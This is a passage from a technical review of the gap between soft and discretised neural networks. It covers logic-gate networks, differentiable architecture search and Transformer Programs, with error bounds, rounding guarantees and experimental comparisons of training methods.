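| 1 | 2 | 0.98 | 1 |
| 3 | 8 | 0.92 | 1 |
| 5 | 32 | 0.72 | 1 |
| 6 | 64 | 0.53 | 1 |
| 7 | 128 | 0.28 | 1 |

After seven layers, rounding the soft output gives 0, while rounding the inputs first gives 1. A histogram of the input values would not reveal this, because they are all within 0.01 of a discrete value. To keep the output above 0.5, each input has to be above about 0.9946 in the seven-layer tree and about 0.9993 in a ten-layer tree.

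Other circuits reduce errors. If both inputs to an OR gate are 0.99, the output is 0.9999. The effect of depth therefore depends on the gates and their inputs.

Kim has a bound for the whole network as well. Since each class score is a sum of neuron outputs, its error is at most the sum of their errors. For cross-entropy, the usual classification loss, this leads to:

|change in loss| ≤ 2(1 − p) × S, plus smaller terms when S is small

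Here p is the probability the hard network assigns to the correct class. S is the sum of 1 − w\* over a group of neurons, for the class where this sum is largest. The change is smaller when the hard network is confident and correct.

The bound is unreliable in deep networks because it counts only the neurons that feed the class scores and assumes they receive the same inputs in the soft and hard networks. Suppose the neuron with weights 0.6 and 0.4 feeds a final neuron that passes its input on with weight 1. The final neuron adds nothing to S, yet on (1, 0) its output is 0.4 in the soft network and 0 in the hard one.

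We can repair this by adding the errors that each neuron inherits. For all 16 soft formulas, a change in one input changes the output by at most the same amount. With binary inputs to the network, this gives:

error of a neuron ≤ (1 − w\*) + error of input a + error of input b

If every neuron in a tree has w\* = 0.99, the bound is 0.01 after one layer, 0.03 after two and 0.07 after three. It reaches 0.63 after six layers, which is too large to guarantee that the rounded answers agree. The bound holds for every binary input, but it roughly doubles with each layer, so it is useful only for networks that are shallow or have weights extremely close to 1.

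Another approach is to calculate the worst-case error for a particular trained network. *Zonotopic Analysis of Quantization Error in Neural Networks* (2026) does this for networks whose numbers have been rounded to a few levels. It starts with a box of inputs, meaning all inputs within a chosen distance of a given one. It then follows a zonotope, a shape that contains every value those inputs can produce, through both the original network and the rounded one. The difference between the two shapes gives upper and lower limits on the error. Unlike a training average, these limits cover every input in the box, though none outside it. They may overstate the error because the shapes can also contain values the networks never produce.

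### Three parts of the risk

So far the question has been how closely the hard network matches the soft one. Gerlach splits the discrete optimality gap, the hard network's distance from the best discrete one, into three parts. Each part compares two values of risk, the average loss over the data distribution:

- The training gap is the risk of the trained soft network minus that of the best possible soft network.
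- The relaxation gap is the risk of the best soft network minus that of the best discrete network.
- The discretisation gap is the risk of the hard network minus that of the trained soft network.

The training, relaxation and discretisation gaps add up to the hard network's risk minus that of the best discrete network, because the middle terms cancel. The training gap can't be negative. The relaxation gap can't be positive, because the possible soft networks include every discrete one. The discretisation gap can have either sign.

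The neuron that chooses between AND and OR shows how these parts combine. In the earlier example, its input is always (1, 0) and the correct output is 1 in 40% of cases. The best soft risk is 0.24 and the best discrete risk, achieved by AND, is 0.40, so the relaxation gap is −0.16.

| Weight on OR after training | Training gap | Relaxation gap | Discretisation gap | Discrete optimality gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
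| 0.40 | 0 | −0.16 | 0.16 | 0 |
| 0.55 | 0.0225 | −0.16 | 0.3375 | 0.20 |
| 1.00 | 0.36 | −0.16 | 0 | 0.20 |

In the top row, hardening raises the risk by 0.16, but the result is still the best discrete network. The bottom row has no discretisation gap, yet its hard network is the worse of the two. In the middle row, the soft network's risk is only 0.0225 above its best, but argmax picks the wrong gate because OR scores slightly higher.

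### Why confident gates are not enough

Argmax can fail when the weights are close together, as in that middle row, but Gerlach's first theorem shows that it can also fail when every gate is almost certain. For any loss with a best prediction z\* and a worse prediction z₀, there is a sequence of increasingly large logic-gate networks whose soft versions all predict z\* and so have the lowest possible risk. As the networks grow, each neuron's weight on its top gate approaches 1. But argmax always gives a network that predicts z₀, so the gap between its risk and that of the best discrete network never shrinks.

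One example in the appendix uses squared error and a label that is 1 with probability 0.64. The best prediction is 0.64, with a risk of 0.2304. Suppose the network has 1,600 neurons, and each can be either the constant gate 0 or the constant gate 1. Every neuron that outputs 1 adds 0.04 to the prediction.

1. Each neuron puts weight 0.99 on the constant 0 and 0.01 on the constant 1, so its soft output is 0.01.
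2. The soft network predicts 1,600 × 0.01 × 0.04 = 0.64, which is the best possible prediction.
3. Argmax picks the constant 0 for every neuron, so the hard network predicts 0 and its risk is 0.64.
4. A discrete network with 16 neurons set to 1 and the other 1,584 set to 0 would also predict 0.64, with a risk of 0.2304.

The hard network is therefore 0.4096 worse than the best discrete one. With 16,000 neurons and a weight of 0.999 on the constant 0, the soft prediction is still 0.64 and the hard prediction is still 0, so the hard network is still 0.4096 worse. The gap stays the same because the error in each neuron falls by a factor of ten while the number of neurons grows by the same factor.

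Average confidence hides the prediction error because the error depends on the sum of 1 − w\* across neurons. That sum is 16 in both networks, and multiplying it by 0.04 gives exactly the error, 0.64. As the network grows, the average entropy per neuron falls from about 0.056 to 0.008, but the total entropy rises from about 90 to 127.

The same kind of failure can occur with cross-entropy loss. If the label is 1 in 88% of cases, the soft network can predict a probability of 0.88 while its hard version predicts 0.5, which raises the loss from about 0.37 to 0.69.

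The theorem shows that such networks exist, not that training usually finds them. The networks in the proof ignore their input and always give the same prediction, and their errors all point in the same direction, whereas errors in a trained network may partly cancel. The theorem also covers only soft networks that minimise the task loss alone. With any entropy penalty, the network with exactly 16 neurons set to 1 would have a lower total loss than the undecided one, since it has the same task loss and no entropy. Gradient descent might still not find that network. If all 1,600 neurons start with the same scores, they get the same gradient and stay equal, so no group of 16 separates from the rest.

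Testing the hard network on similar data would easily reveal the failure here, because the training and relaxation gaps are both zero and the whole 0.4096 appears in the discretisation gap. The theorem rules out using the confidence of individual gates as a substitute for that test.

In the trained image classifiers that Gerlach examined, switching a neuron to its top gate typically changed its output by about 0.002. That is encouraging but not enough by itself, because in the example with 16,000 neurons each output changes by even less, 0.001.

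### Rounding with a guarantee

Argmax chooses each neuron's gate separately. Gerlach shows that a rule based on the whole network's risk can guarantee a final network whose risk is no higher than the average for networks drawn at random according to the weights. The rule fixes one neuron at a time. For each candidate gate, it calculates the average risk with the remaining neurons' gates drawn at random according to their weights, and it keeps the candidate with the lowest average. The lowest average can't be higher than the weighted average over all the candidates, so no step raises the expected risk.

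In the example with 1,600 neurons, a random network has an average risk of about 0.256, compared with 0.64 for argmax. The rule does better than its guarantee. It sets a neuron to 1 whenever the expected total would otherwise fall too far below 16, and ends with a total of exactly 16.

With 16 possible gates per neuron, 100 unfixed neurons allow 16¹⁰⁰ discrete networks, too many to average over directly. The soft network's forward pass estimates this average with much less computation, but the two can differ. Suppose a neuron that outputs 1 with probability 0.4 feeds both inputs of an AND gate. The gate's average output over discrete networks is 0.4, while the soft formula gives 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16. Gerlach proves that the estimate is good when this mismatch is small and the possible discrete networks give similar predictions.

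A different guarantee, that rounding won't raise the loss, depends on the loss's shape. *Unsupervised Learning for Combinatorial Optimization with Principled Objective Relaxation* (2022) trains a network to propose soft solutions to problems with discrete answers, then rounds them. It requires the loss to be concave in each variable separately, so that a graph of the loss against any one variable never dips below the straight line between its ends. The loss at one of those ends, 0 or 1, is then no higher than at the current value, so each variable in turn can be rounded to its better end without raising the loss.

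Rounding a value to the nearer of 0 and 1 can raise the loss even when moving it to the other would lower it. For example, the loss (x − 0.4)² + x(1 − x) simplifies to 0.16 + 0.2x, which is 0.30 at x = 0.7. Rounding x to 1 raises the loss to 0.36, while moving it to 0 lowers the loss to 0.16.

This guarantee applies to each new problem separately, because the loss measures how good a proposed solution is without comparing it to a correct answer. A classifier can't use the guarantee in the same way on a new image, because its loss depends on a label that the image doesn't yet have.

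## Controlled experiments on logic-gate networks

Logic-gate networks suit experiments on the discretisation gap because researchers can run the same trained network in soft and hard form and compare the outputs.

In the standard design, each neuron learns a weighted mixture of 16 Boolean gates. An argmax later keeps only the highest-scoring gate, which leaves a circuit that a chip can run directly. Each neuron has fixed connections to two randomly picked neurons in the previous layer, so training adjusts only the 16 scores per neuron.

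Most of the experiments use two image datasets with ten classes each, so random guessing is right 10% of the time. MNIST contains handwritten digits, and logic-gate networks classify about 98% of them correctly. CIFAR-10 contains small colour photographs and is much harder. The networks compared here classify roughly 50% to 71% of them correctly.

### Precedents in architecture search

Researchers met the same problem earlier in neural architecture search, which automates network design. *DARTS* (2018) trains a softmax-weighted mixture of candidate operations for each connection in a network, then uses an argmax to pick one.

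The mixture and the network derived from it can behave very differently. *Discretization-Aware Architecture Search* (2020) reports that hardening a trained DARTS mixture cut its CIFAR-10 accuracy from 87.87% to 10.34%, which is about chance. One cause is near-ties between operations. *Regularizing Differentiable Architecture Search with Smooth Activation* (2025) cites a connection whose top three weights were 0.176, 0.174 and 0.170. Argmax keeps only the first operation, which leads by 0.002, and discards the others, which hold 82% of the total weight.

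Some researchers traced the drop to the curvature of the loss, which is described by the Hessian, the matrix of the loss's second derivatives. A large Hessian means that the loss curves sharply. At a minimum the slope is zero, so the rise in loss from moving the weights to a discrete choice depends mainly on the curvature and how far the weights move. *Stabilizing Differentiable Architecture Search via Perturbation-based Regularization* (2020), which introduced Smooth DARTS, gives the size of the Hessian times the square of that distance as an approximate limit on the drop. Smooth DARTS perturbs the weights during the search, either at random or in the most harmful direction, and this kept the Hessian smaller.

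*Rethinking Architecture Selection in Differentiable NAS* (2021) presents evidence that the size of an operation's weight does not show how much the operation contributes. It instead selects operations by how much the mixed network's performance depends on them, which consistently found better architectures in mixtures trained the same way.

*Weight-Sharing Neural Architecture Search* (2020) lists remedies that later reappeared in logic-gate networks, such as using discrete choices throughout the search and removing options gradually. It also notes that the safest remedy, if compute is unlimited, is to retrain every candidate architecture. This is not an option for logic-gate networks because, as Yousefi and colleagues point out, a gate has no parameters of its own, so nothing is left to retrain once argmax has chosen it. The number of possible networks is also far larger, about 10^3,700,000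 for their largest model compared with at most 10^18 in typical architecture searches.

### A gap that grows with depth

Yousefi and colleagues measured the gap on CIFAR-10 in networks with 6, 8, 10 and 12 layers of 256,000 neurons. They trained some networks in the usual soft way and others with straight-through Gumbel-softmax, which combines random noise with hard choices. Each run could use up to 48 GPU hours.

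Hardening a soft network reduced its accuracy by about 3%. This gap was larger in deeper networks and took longer to close. Noisy hard training reduced the gap by 98% and kept it small at every depth. It also matched the hardened soft network's best accuracy about 4.5 times faster. However, the 12-layer soft network was still improving when its training time ran out, so longer training might have narrowed its gap.

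In smaller soft networks, with six layers of 64,000 neurons, the gap depended on which images they used to measure it:

| Images | Gap on training images | Gap on test images |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.0 | 0.17 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.0 | 1.31 |
| CIFAR-100 (100 classes) | 3.05 | 0.76 |

The gaps are in percentage points. On CIFAR-10, both the soft and hard networks classified every training image correctly, so a check on those images would have found no gap. On CIFAR-100, the gap was four times as large on the training images as on the test images.

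Yousefi and colleagues also used the entropy of each neuron's gate weights to measure how far it had settled on one gate. Untrained neurons with random scores have an average entropy of about 2.27, compared with 2.77 for 16 equal weights. In the 12-layer soft network, 49.81% of neurons still had an entropy within or above the normal range for untrained neurons, and most of these were in the early layers. With noisy hard training, the figure was 0.00%.

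#### The curvature explanation

Yousefi and colleagues explain their results much as Smooth DARTS does. Noise exposes the network to many slightly different scores, so training should favour regions where the loss is flat and hardening does little damage. For one softmax choice at temperature τ, they prove that:

average loss with noise = loss without noise + (π²/12τ²) × T + terms of order 1/τ³

T is the trace of the Hessian, the sum of the second derivatives of the loss with respect to the scaled scores (each score divided by the temperature τ). Its coefficient is about 0.2 at a temperature of 2, 0.8 at 1 and 82 at 0.1, so the noise should discourage curvature most strongly at low temperatures. But the terms the formula omits grow even faster as the temperature falls, so the formula is also least reliable at low temperatures.

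They estimated the trace in trained networks and found that it did fall with the temperature. But the estimates were negative, and a more negative trace does not by itself mean a flatter loss. The gap was also small at every temperature they tried, from 0.01 to 2. They say a temperature of 2 gives almost no smoothing, so smoothing is unlikely to explain the small gap there.

A further test removed the hard choices and kept the noise. Noise alone changed the speed of learning and the gap. Adding hard choices slowed learning slightly but reduced the gap further. This suggested that hard choices also had an effect, but the test did not show what they would do without noise.

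### Separating noise from hard choices

Kim tested all four combinations of a soft or hard forward pass with or without Gumbel noise. The main experiment used MNIST images with every pixel set to 0 or 1, which removes the computation gap. The networks had four to six layers of 64,000 neurons, and Kim trained each version three times at five temperatures from 0.05 to 2. For six layers, the gaps in percentage points were:

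| Forward pass | Noise | Peak gap, temperature 0.5 | Peak gap, temperature 1 | Peak gap, temperature 2 | Final gap, temperature 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soft | None | 0.1 | 0.1 | 24 | 0.6 |
| Soft | Gumbel | 7 | 17 | 40 | 2.1 |
| Hard | None | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Hard | Gumbel | 0.1 | 0.3 | 1.1 | 0.0 |

At temperatures from 0.05 to 1, noise-free soft training ended with a gap that rounded to zero, and the gap never exceeded 0.1 points during training. At a temperature of 2, the gap peaked at 0.3 points with four layers, 1.6 with five and 24 in the deepest network, but the 24-point gap closed by the end of training. It could therefore affect a network whose training was stopped early, but not one deployed after training finished.

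The method guarantees the zero gaps for noise-free hard training. Comparing noisy soft training with noisy hard training is more informative, because they use the same noise and differ only in the forward pass. At a temperature of 2, the peak gap was 40 points for soft training and 1.1 points for hard training. With only three runs each and large variation between the soft runs, even this difference is not statistically significant by the usual standard (p = 0.093).

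The effect of noise on soft training varied with the task. On MNIST, noise made the peak gap larger at every temperature, but on CIFAR-10, with six layers and a temperature of 2, it reduced the peak gap from 9 points to 0.4. Kim suggests that a harder task may allow less hedging, but this would not explain why the gap was larger without noise. The CIFAR-10 result agrees with the test by Yousefi and colleagues in which noise alone helped.

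#### Why soft networks often settle anyway

Kim's formula for the gradient shows how a soft neuron can settle on one gate without any penalty on undecided values. For a gate j with score zⱼ, weight wⱼ and output gⱼ, the gradient is:

∂L/∂zⱼ = (δ/τ) × wⱼ × (gⱼ − h)

Here h is the mixture's output, and δ is the slope of the loss with respect to the neuron's output. For the neuron with weight 0.6 on AND and 0.4 on OR, the input (1, 0) gives 0 from AND, 1 from OR and 0.4 from the mixture. If a higher output would reduce the loss, training raises the score for OR and lowers the score for AND by the same amount. A gate that is consistently better than the mixture therefore gains weight from the others.

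In Kim's six-layer MNIST networks at a temperature of 1, the average weight on the top gate ranged across layers from 75% to 96% with noise-free soft training, 84% to 93% with noise-free hard training, and 45% to 66% with noisy soft training. Kim concludes that noise, rather than the soft forward pass alone, was the main reason these networks spread weight across several gates.

Noise-free soft training left far more neurons undecided in the 12-layer CIFAR-10 networks of Yousefi and colleagues. Those networks were deeper and had a harder task, so Kim's MNIST result may not apply to them.

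### The collapse of noisy hard training

Noisy hard training failed in Kim's experiments when the temperature was too low. On binary MNIST, the hard network was about 98% accurate at temperatures of 0.5 and above but only about 50% accurate at 0.05. The noisy version that ran during training was 40 points less accurate still, at about 11%, which is close to guessing.

The temperature does not affect which gate the forward pass selects, so the problem must come from the gradient. At a low temperature, almost all of the gradient goes to the gate that the noise selected. Kim argues that if this is a poor gate early in training, the gradient can reinforce it and leave better gates with too little signal to recover. Without noise, the forward pass selects the same gate every time until the scores change, and accuracy stayed within about 1 point across all five temperatures.

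Kim's remedy is CAGE, short for Confidence-Adaptive Gradient Estimation. It keeps the hard forward pass but adjusts the temperature of the gradient as the network becomes more confident:

1. It finds the weight on the top gate in each neuron and averages these weights over the network.
2. It smooths this average over recent training steps to get a confidence c.
3. It sets the temperature to 3 − 2.5 × (c − 1/16)/(1 − 1/16).

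If all 16 gates have equal weight, the confidence c is 1/16 and the temperature is 3. The temperature falls to 2.5 at c = 0.25 and to about 0.77 at c = 0.9. The gradient therefore reaches many gates early in training, and narrows only after most neurons give one gate clearly more weight than the others.

With CAGE, noisy hard training reached at least 98.2% on binary MNIST in every run of the temperature comparison. The results were steady largely because CAGE sets its own temperature. Its main benefit is that developers don't have to search for a good one. On CIFAR-10, the best accuracy of noise-free hard training was about 58.1% both with and without CAGE, but without CAGE it dropped to 50.9% at the worst temperature.

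Some of what Kim calls a collapse may be very slow learning. On CIFAR-10, Kim's noisy hard networks, trained for 60,000 steps, reached only 18.9% accuracy at their worst temperature. Yousefi and colleagues used the same basic method and reached 56.4% at a temperature of 0.05 and 54.6% at 0.01, but they needed about 600,000 and 970,000 steps to get within 1 point of their best accuracy at those temperatures. Their networks were also deeper and wider and were trained with a lower learning rate, so we can't tell how much of the difference is due to training time.

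### What the experiments settle

Kim raises three objections to the curvature explanation. The formula assumes a soft forward pass, although the method it is meant to explain uses a hard one. The formula also describes a single choice whose weights feed directly into the loss, whereas a deep network has many layers in between. Finally, soft and hard training had very different gaps under the same noise.

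The experiments show that noise is neither necessary nor sufficient for a small gap. Noise-free hard training has no selection gap, and noise-free soft training often ends with almost none. Noisy soft training can have a large one. Hard choices are enough to remove the selection gap, so curvature is not needed to explain why noisy hard training has a small gap once its neurons settle.

But Kim did not measure curvature, so the experiment does not rule out an effect of curvature on soft networks. A flat loss could still make hardening less harmful, and the CIFAR-10 results do not rule out that noise helps in this way. A test would need to vary the curvature of soft networks while keeping the weights on their top gates about the same.

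The dispute is also about the selection gap, not the quality of the final circuit. Hard training doesn't always make each neuron commit to a gate that works well on its own, although Kim argues that it does. In the earlier example where the correct output on (1, 0) is 1 in 40% of cases, noise-free hard training pushes the neuron towards OR while it is using AND, then back towards AND once it switches to OR. The final gate therefore depends on when training stops. If training stops on OR, the worse choice, the selection gap is still zero.

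### Redundant and constant gates

Rüttgers, Aczel and colleagues (2025), in *Light Differentiable Logic Gate Networks*, attribute much of the gap to the way neurons represent their choice. The 16 gates overlap, so the gate with the largest weight may not be the one most similar to the mixture. In their example, a neuron has weight 0.4 on the gate that copies input a, 0.3 on the gate that copies b and 0.3 on OR:

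| Input (a, b) | Soft output | Copy a (argmax) | OR |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (0, 1) | 0.6 | 0 | 1 |
| (1, 0) | 0.7 | 1 | 1 |
| (1, 1) | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Taking the argmax gives the gate that copies a, although OR is closer to the neuron's behaviour. Rüttgers and colleagues replace the 16 weights with four numbers between 0 and 1, one for each row of the truth table. Rounding each number to 0 or 1 then always gives the closest gate.

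The experiments used convolutional networks on CIFAR-100. At five times the original depth, the hard networks with four parameters per neuron were more than 1.3 times as accurate as those with 16 weights per neuron. The soft networks differed in accuracy by only a few percentage points, so most of the difference between the hard networks came from hardening.

The new design also changes the effect of weight decay, a common form of regularisation that pulls parameters towards zero. A parameter of zero gives an output of 0.5 in this design, so weight decay makes neurons less discrete, and Rüttgers and colleagues had to turn it off.

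The available gates and network width matter too. In *Fully Trainable Deep Differentiable Logic Gate Networks and Lookup Table Networks*, Mommen, Keuninckx and colleagues (2026) trained networks to choose both their connections and their gates, with hard choices for both in the forward pass. They then ran the networks in soft form and subtracted the best hard accuracy from the best soft accuracy. Because they had trained the hard network, this gap measures how well the soft version matches it, and it need not be zero.

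The gap became much smaller when Mommen and colleagues removed the gate that always outputs 0 and the gate that always outputs 1 from every layer except the last. These gates ignore their inputs and so block information, yet they had been the most common in the earlier layers. Without them, the gap on MNIST grew only slightly with depth, up to ten layers. Networks with wider layers also had smaller gaps on all three datasets tested.

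Even soft training can end with a very small gap. *LILogic Net* (2025) reports a large gap early in training, before the neurons have converged, but a final gap below 0.1 percentage points.

### Which gates are safe to fix

Gerlach hardened one neuron at a time in convolutional networks trained on CIFAR-10, replacing the neuron's mixture with its top gate and leaving the rest of the network soft. Gerlach measured the resulting change in loss and asked whether a simpler measurement could predict it.

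Entropy is the obvious candidate, and the alternative is the gradient-based score that Gerlach also uses for freezing. Gerlach compared them using rank correlation, which is 1 when two measurements put the neurons in the same order and 0 when their orders are unrelated. The results below are averages over five training runs for the smaller model in each design, Compact and TreeLogicNet.

| Convolutional layer | Entropy, Compact | Gradient score, Compact | Entropy, TreeLogicNet | Gradient score, TreeLogicNet |
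|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.74 | 0.45 | 0.58 |
| 2 | 0.37 | 0.79 | 0.26 | 0.77 |
| 3 | 0.28 | 0.87 | 0.08 | 0.76 |
| 4 | 0.05 | 0.99 | 0.02 | 0.68 |

Entropy predicted the harm weakly in the earlier layers and barely at all in the later ones. The gradient score predicted it better in every layer. An undecided neuron can be harmless if later layers hardly use its output, and a small change in an important neuron can do a lot of harm. Counting undecided neurons, as Yousefi and colleagues did, therefore gives little information about how much accuracy a network will lose.

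The score did not work for choosing a different gate. When Gerlach picked the lowest-scoring of all 16 gates, the predicted and actual effects were often negatively correlated, with correlations as low as −0.63. The score is reliable only for small changes, but switching to that gate typically moved a neuron's output by about 0.65, compared with about 0.002 for the top gate. Restricting the choice to gates that caused small changes seemed to help, but the benefit disappeared when Gerlach chose the gates on one set of images and tested them on another.

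Gerlach therefore keeps the top gate and uses the score only to decide when to freeze it. The table compares this method, TaskFreeze, with several alternatives. The figures are the final hard networks' percentage accuracy on CIFAR-10 test images.

| Method | Compact, small | Compact, medium | TreeLogicNet, small | TreeLogicNet, medium |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soft training, argmax at the end | 64.63 | 67.67 | 59.29 | 70.49 |
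| TaskFreeze | 66.25 | 69.34 | 60.76 | 71.31 |
| Freeze each neuron when its entropy settles | 64.11 | 68.47 | 59.97 | 70.95 |
| Freeze each layer when its entropy settles | 64.10 | 67.67 | 60.63 | 71.44 |
| Freeze all neurons at once | 66.41 | 69.26 | 60.50 | 71.15 |
| CAGE | 63.32 | 68.23 | 59.98 | 71.05 |

TaskFreeze was 0.8 to 1.7 points more accurate than soft training followed by argmax, and it beat neuron-by-neuron freezing based on entropy in all four models. But freezing every neuron at once was about as accurate as TaskFreeze, so better predictions about individual neurons brought little extra accuracy.

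The results for layer-by-layer freezing also depended on the rest of the training procedure. Training the Compact networks includes a regular search for new connections between neurons. When Gerlach stopped this search at the start of freezing, the accuracy of layer-by-layer freezing in the small model rose from 64.10% to 65.99%, close to that of TaskFreeze.

CAGE uses hard choices throughout training to match the network's behaviour at inference, whereas a soft-trained network has to be hardened afterwards. CAGE was more accurate than soft training in three of the four models, but 1.3 points less accurate in the small Compact model.

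## Transformers trained to become programs, and checks of the result

Developers can harden a small transformer into a program much as they harden a logic-gate network into a circuit, but more kinds of choice have to become discrete at once, and some of them depend on the input. Many tasks also need an answer with several parts, all of them correct. However, some of these programs have so few possible inputs that a computer can test every one.

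### How a Transformer Program works

In an ordinary transformer, each part of a layer adds its output to a shared vector, so different pieces of information overlap in the same numbers. In a Transformer Program, Friedman and colleagues give each piece its own slot, which holds one named variable, such as the token, its position or the output of a particular attention head. Each variable has a fixed number of possible values, and new outputs go into new slots without changing the old ones.

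An attention head works in four steps:

1. It reads one variable as the query, one as the key and one as the value.
2. A table lists one matching key for each possible query.
3. At each position, the head selects the nearest position with the matching key, or the first token if there is no match.
4. It copies the value from the selected position into a new slot.

Other heads count the matching positions instead of selecting one. Feed-forward layers, which work on one position at a time, read two variables and output a third. Because each input can take only a limited number of values, a lookup table can cover every case. A final classifier adds up real-valued scores for each possible answer and picks the answer with the highest total.

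Two attention heads are enough for a simple memory task. The input alternates letters and numbers and ends with a letter, and the answer is the number that followed that letter earlier. For a1b2b2a, the answer is 1. The first head copies the previous token to each position, so the position holding "1" also stores "a". At the final "a", the second head selects the position that stores "a" and copies its token, 1. The network that Friedman and colleagues trained on this task made no errors on the test set.

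During training, Gumbel-softmax mixtures replace the discrete choices, and the temperature falls from 3.0 to 0.01. At the final temperature, each draw is close to a single choice, but noise can still change which option is selected unless one scores much higher than the rest. After hardening, a converter writes each attention head as a series of if-statements and each feed-forward layer as a lookup table. One such program, published by Friedman and colleagues, sorts 3, 1, 4, 2, 4, 0 into 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 4.

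On five of seven small algorithmic tasks, the programs got more than 99% of output tokens right. They also did well on one language task, finding the names of people, places and organisations in news articles. The best program's F1 score, which penalises both missed names and false alarms, was 76.1, compared with 70.5 for a standard transformer.

Results were worse on larger versions of the algorithmic tasks. When Friedman and colleagues doubled both the maximum length and the number of symbols from 8 to 16, the programs scored more than 50 percentage points below standard transformers in the hardest case.

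To find out why, they studied the task of reversing a sequence, for which they could write a correct two-layer program by hand. Programs trained from random starting values predicted only about 24% of tokens correctly. They then set the choices in both attention heads and the inputs of the feed-forward layer to match the correct program, and learned the rest by training. Two of three runs reached 99.9% accuracy, and the third reached 80.8%. When they left only the choice of variables for the second head to be learned, accuracy was between 14% and 20%.

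In Gerlach's terms, this is a large discrete optimality gap, which a comparison of the soft and hard networks could miss.

### Why one score is not enough

Friedman and colleagues describe the Python program as functionally identical to the transformer, which here refers to the hard network. The soft network can give different answers because its heads read mixtures of variables and its attention can draw on several positions at once.

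The hard network and the program should agree, but this depends on a correct conversion and on the numerical precision of the classifier's weights. In one program that Lee and colleagues examined, the two highest scores for an answer were 13.77100 and 13.76628, which would tie if rounded to two decimal places. All three versions therefore need to be evaluated separately.

Friedman and colleagues measured accuracy by counting correct tokens, but a sum with one wrong digit is still wrong. If an answer has ten tokens and each has an independent 90% chance of being right, the whole answer is right only about 35% of the time.

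Lee and colleagues trained 2,160 Transformer Programs on nine tasks and counted correct tokens and correct whole answers. The table shows the best baseline for four of the tasks. Frequency ranking means listing the values in a sequence from most to least frequent. In "addition with hints", letters mark the place of each digit.

| Task | Correct tokens | Correct whole answers |
|---|---|---|
| Reversal | 99.96% | 99.79% |
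| Addition with hints | 91.52% | 39.66% |
| Frequency ranking | 82.89% | 16.45% |
| Addition | 75.12% | 2.73% |

These were the best of many runs. On addition, three of the five runs with the selected settings got no whole answers right.

### Accuracy lost on the way to discreteness

The largest measured gap came from a later addition experiment that used different training examples and a larger network. After 71 passes through the training data, the soft network got 90.50% of whole answers right. The program that Lee and colleagues extracted from the same saved parameters got 14.16% right.

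The scoring differed slightly between the two versions. The soft network also had to predict the filler tokens after the answer, while the program was scored only on the digits. The soft network had the stricter test, so this difference can't explain its higher score.

The checkpoint came from early in a run of 500 passes. If the temperature fell at a steady rate from 3.0 to 0.01 over the whole run, it was still about 1.3 at that point. At that temperature the network could rely heavily on mixtures, which would help explain why hardening did so much damage.

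Training for longer at lower temperatures helped but did not preserve the soft network's accuracy. The run ended at 56.12%, about four times the accuracy of the early program but 34 points below the soft peak. Results also varied with the seed, the number that determines a run's random starting values. The seed with the best final result in this experiment, 69.60%, did not have the highest soft peak, so choosing a network by its best soft score can miss the one with the best final result.

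Lee and colleagues found a similar pattern in the double histogram task. For each value in a sequence, the network has to give how many distinct values occur as often as that one. In 1, 5, 1, 2, only the value 1 occurs twice, while 5 and 2 each occur once, so the answer is 1, 2, 1, 2. All five seeds reached a soft accuracy above 99.89%, but the final programs scored 32.01%, 77.28%, 92.10%, 96.90% and 100%.

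In these runs, the soft network became less accurate as the temperature fell. As Maddison and colleagues warned, later layers can come to rely on mixtures. By the end of training, the soft and hard networks may agree closely because both have become worse. A small final discretisation gap therefore doesn't show that making the network discrete preserved its accuracy. Checking that also requires comparing the final network with the best soft network from earlier in training.

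### What entropy regularisation added

Lee and colleagues also tested entropy regularisation on addition. The figures below are percentages of correct tokens in the final networks.

| Seed | Comparison run | Entropy regularisation, longer training and more data | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13877 | 90.23 | 91.79 | +1.56 |
| 27983 | 92.76 | 96.98 | +4.22 |
| 47389 | 89.48 | 93.32 | +3.84 |
| 51229 | 94.22 | 92.71 | −1.51 |
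| 56543 | 91.36 | 90.34 | −1.02 |
| Mean | 91.61 | 93.03 | +1.42 |

Accuracy improved for three seeds, including the two weakest, and fell for the other two, including the strongest. The average improvement may be unrelated to entropy, because the regularised networks trained for 500 passes instead of 250 and Lee and colleagues requested more training data for them. The comparison also does not cover whole answers or the gap between soft and hard networks. It is therefore weak evidence that the regularisation helped, and no evidence that it made the soft network a better guide to the hard one.

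Other changes to the training procedure did worse. On frequency ranking, raising and lowering the temperature in three cycles reduced average token accuracy from 81.78% to 55.38%. Another set of changes, including a smoother transition to discrete choices, reduced it to 64.98%.

Changing the training examples made a much bigger difference. In separate addition experiments, Lee and colleagues used more data and a different mix of one- and two-digit numbers, and the share of entirely correct answers rose from 2.73% to 58.48%. With a larger network and other changes, it reached 76.30%.

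### When the gap closes during annealing

*Weights to Code* introduced the Discrete Transformer, which has separate slots like those of Transformer Programs but stores an ordinary number in each one. Attention heads copy a number from one position to another, and small feed-forward networks usually combine two numbers at a time. Only the choices of what to read and where to attend become discrete, so the stored numbers can remain fractions.

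Training starts with Gumbel-softmax and gradually switches to a version of sparsemax, a similar function that, unlike softmax, can give exact zeros. The output is a blend of the two:

p = (1 − α) × p_softmax + α × p_sparsemax

Here α rises from 0 to 1 as the temperature falls from 10 to 0.1. The temperature falls by the same factor in each step, so it reaches 1 halfway through, when α is already 0.91.

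On five tasks, the researchers tracked the soft loss and the extra loss from switching to hard choices. The soft loss fell first, and the extra loss fell later, as the network's highest-weighted choices of what to read settled. The delay was clearest on two physics tasks, predicting the motion of a spring and of a free body. A check midway through training would have found a network that worked well with soft choices but not with hard ones. In these runs, unlike most of the double-histogram runs, further annealing removed the extra loss without losing the solution.

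Slower annealing also lowered the training loss of a large version of the network on the spring task. The loss was 0.0037 when annealing took 25 passes through the data, 0.0000024 with 50 passes and 0.0000004 with 100. The extra time may have let the network resolve competition between parts that were learning the same job.

The Discrete Transformer's programs scored 100% on 20 of 24 tasks with whole-number answers, including sums, maximums, bitwise operations and parity. They also closely matched the correct outputs on five tasks with fractional answers, such as moving averages and the height of a falling object. The four failures were:

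| Task | Accuracy of extracted program | Average training loss |
|---|---|---|
| Simulating motion in a magnetic field | 2% | 112 |
| Dividing a binary number by 3 | 67% | 0.22 |
| Recognising balanced brackets | 98% | 0.021 |
| Adding binary numbers | 99% | 0.025 |

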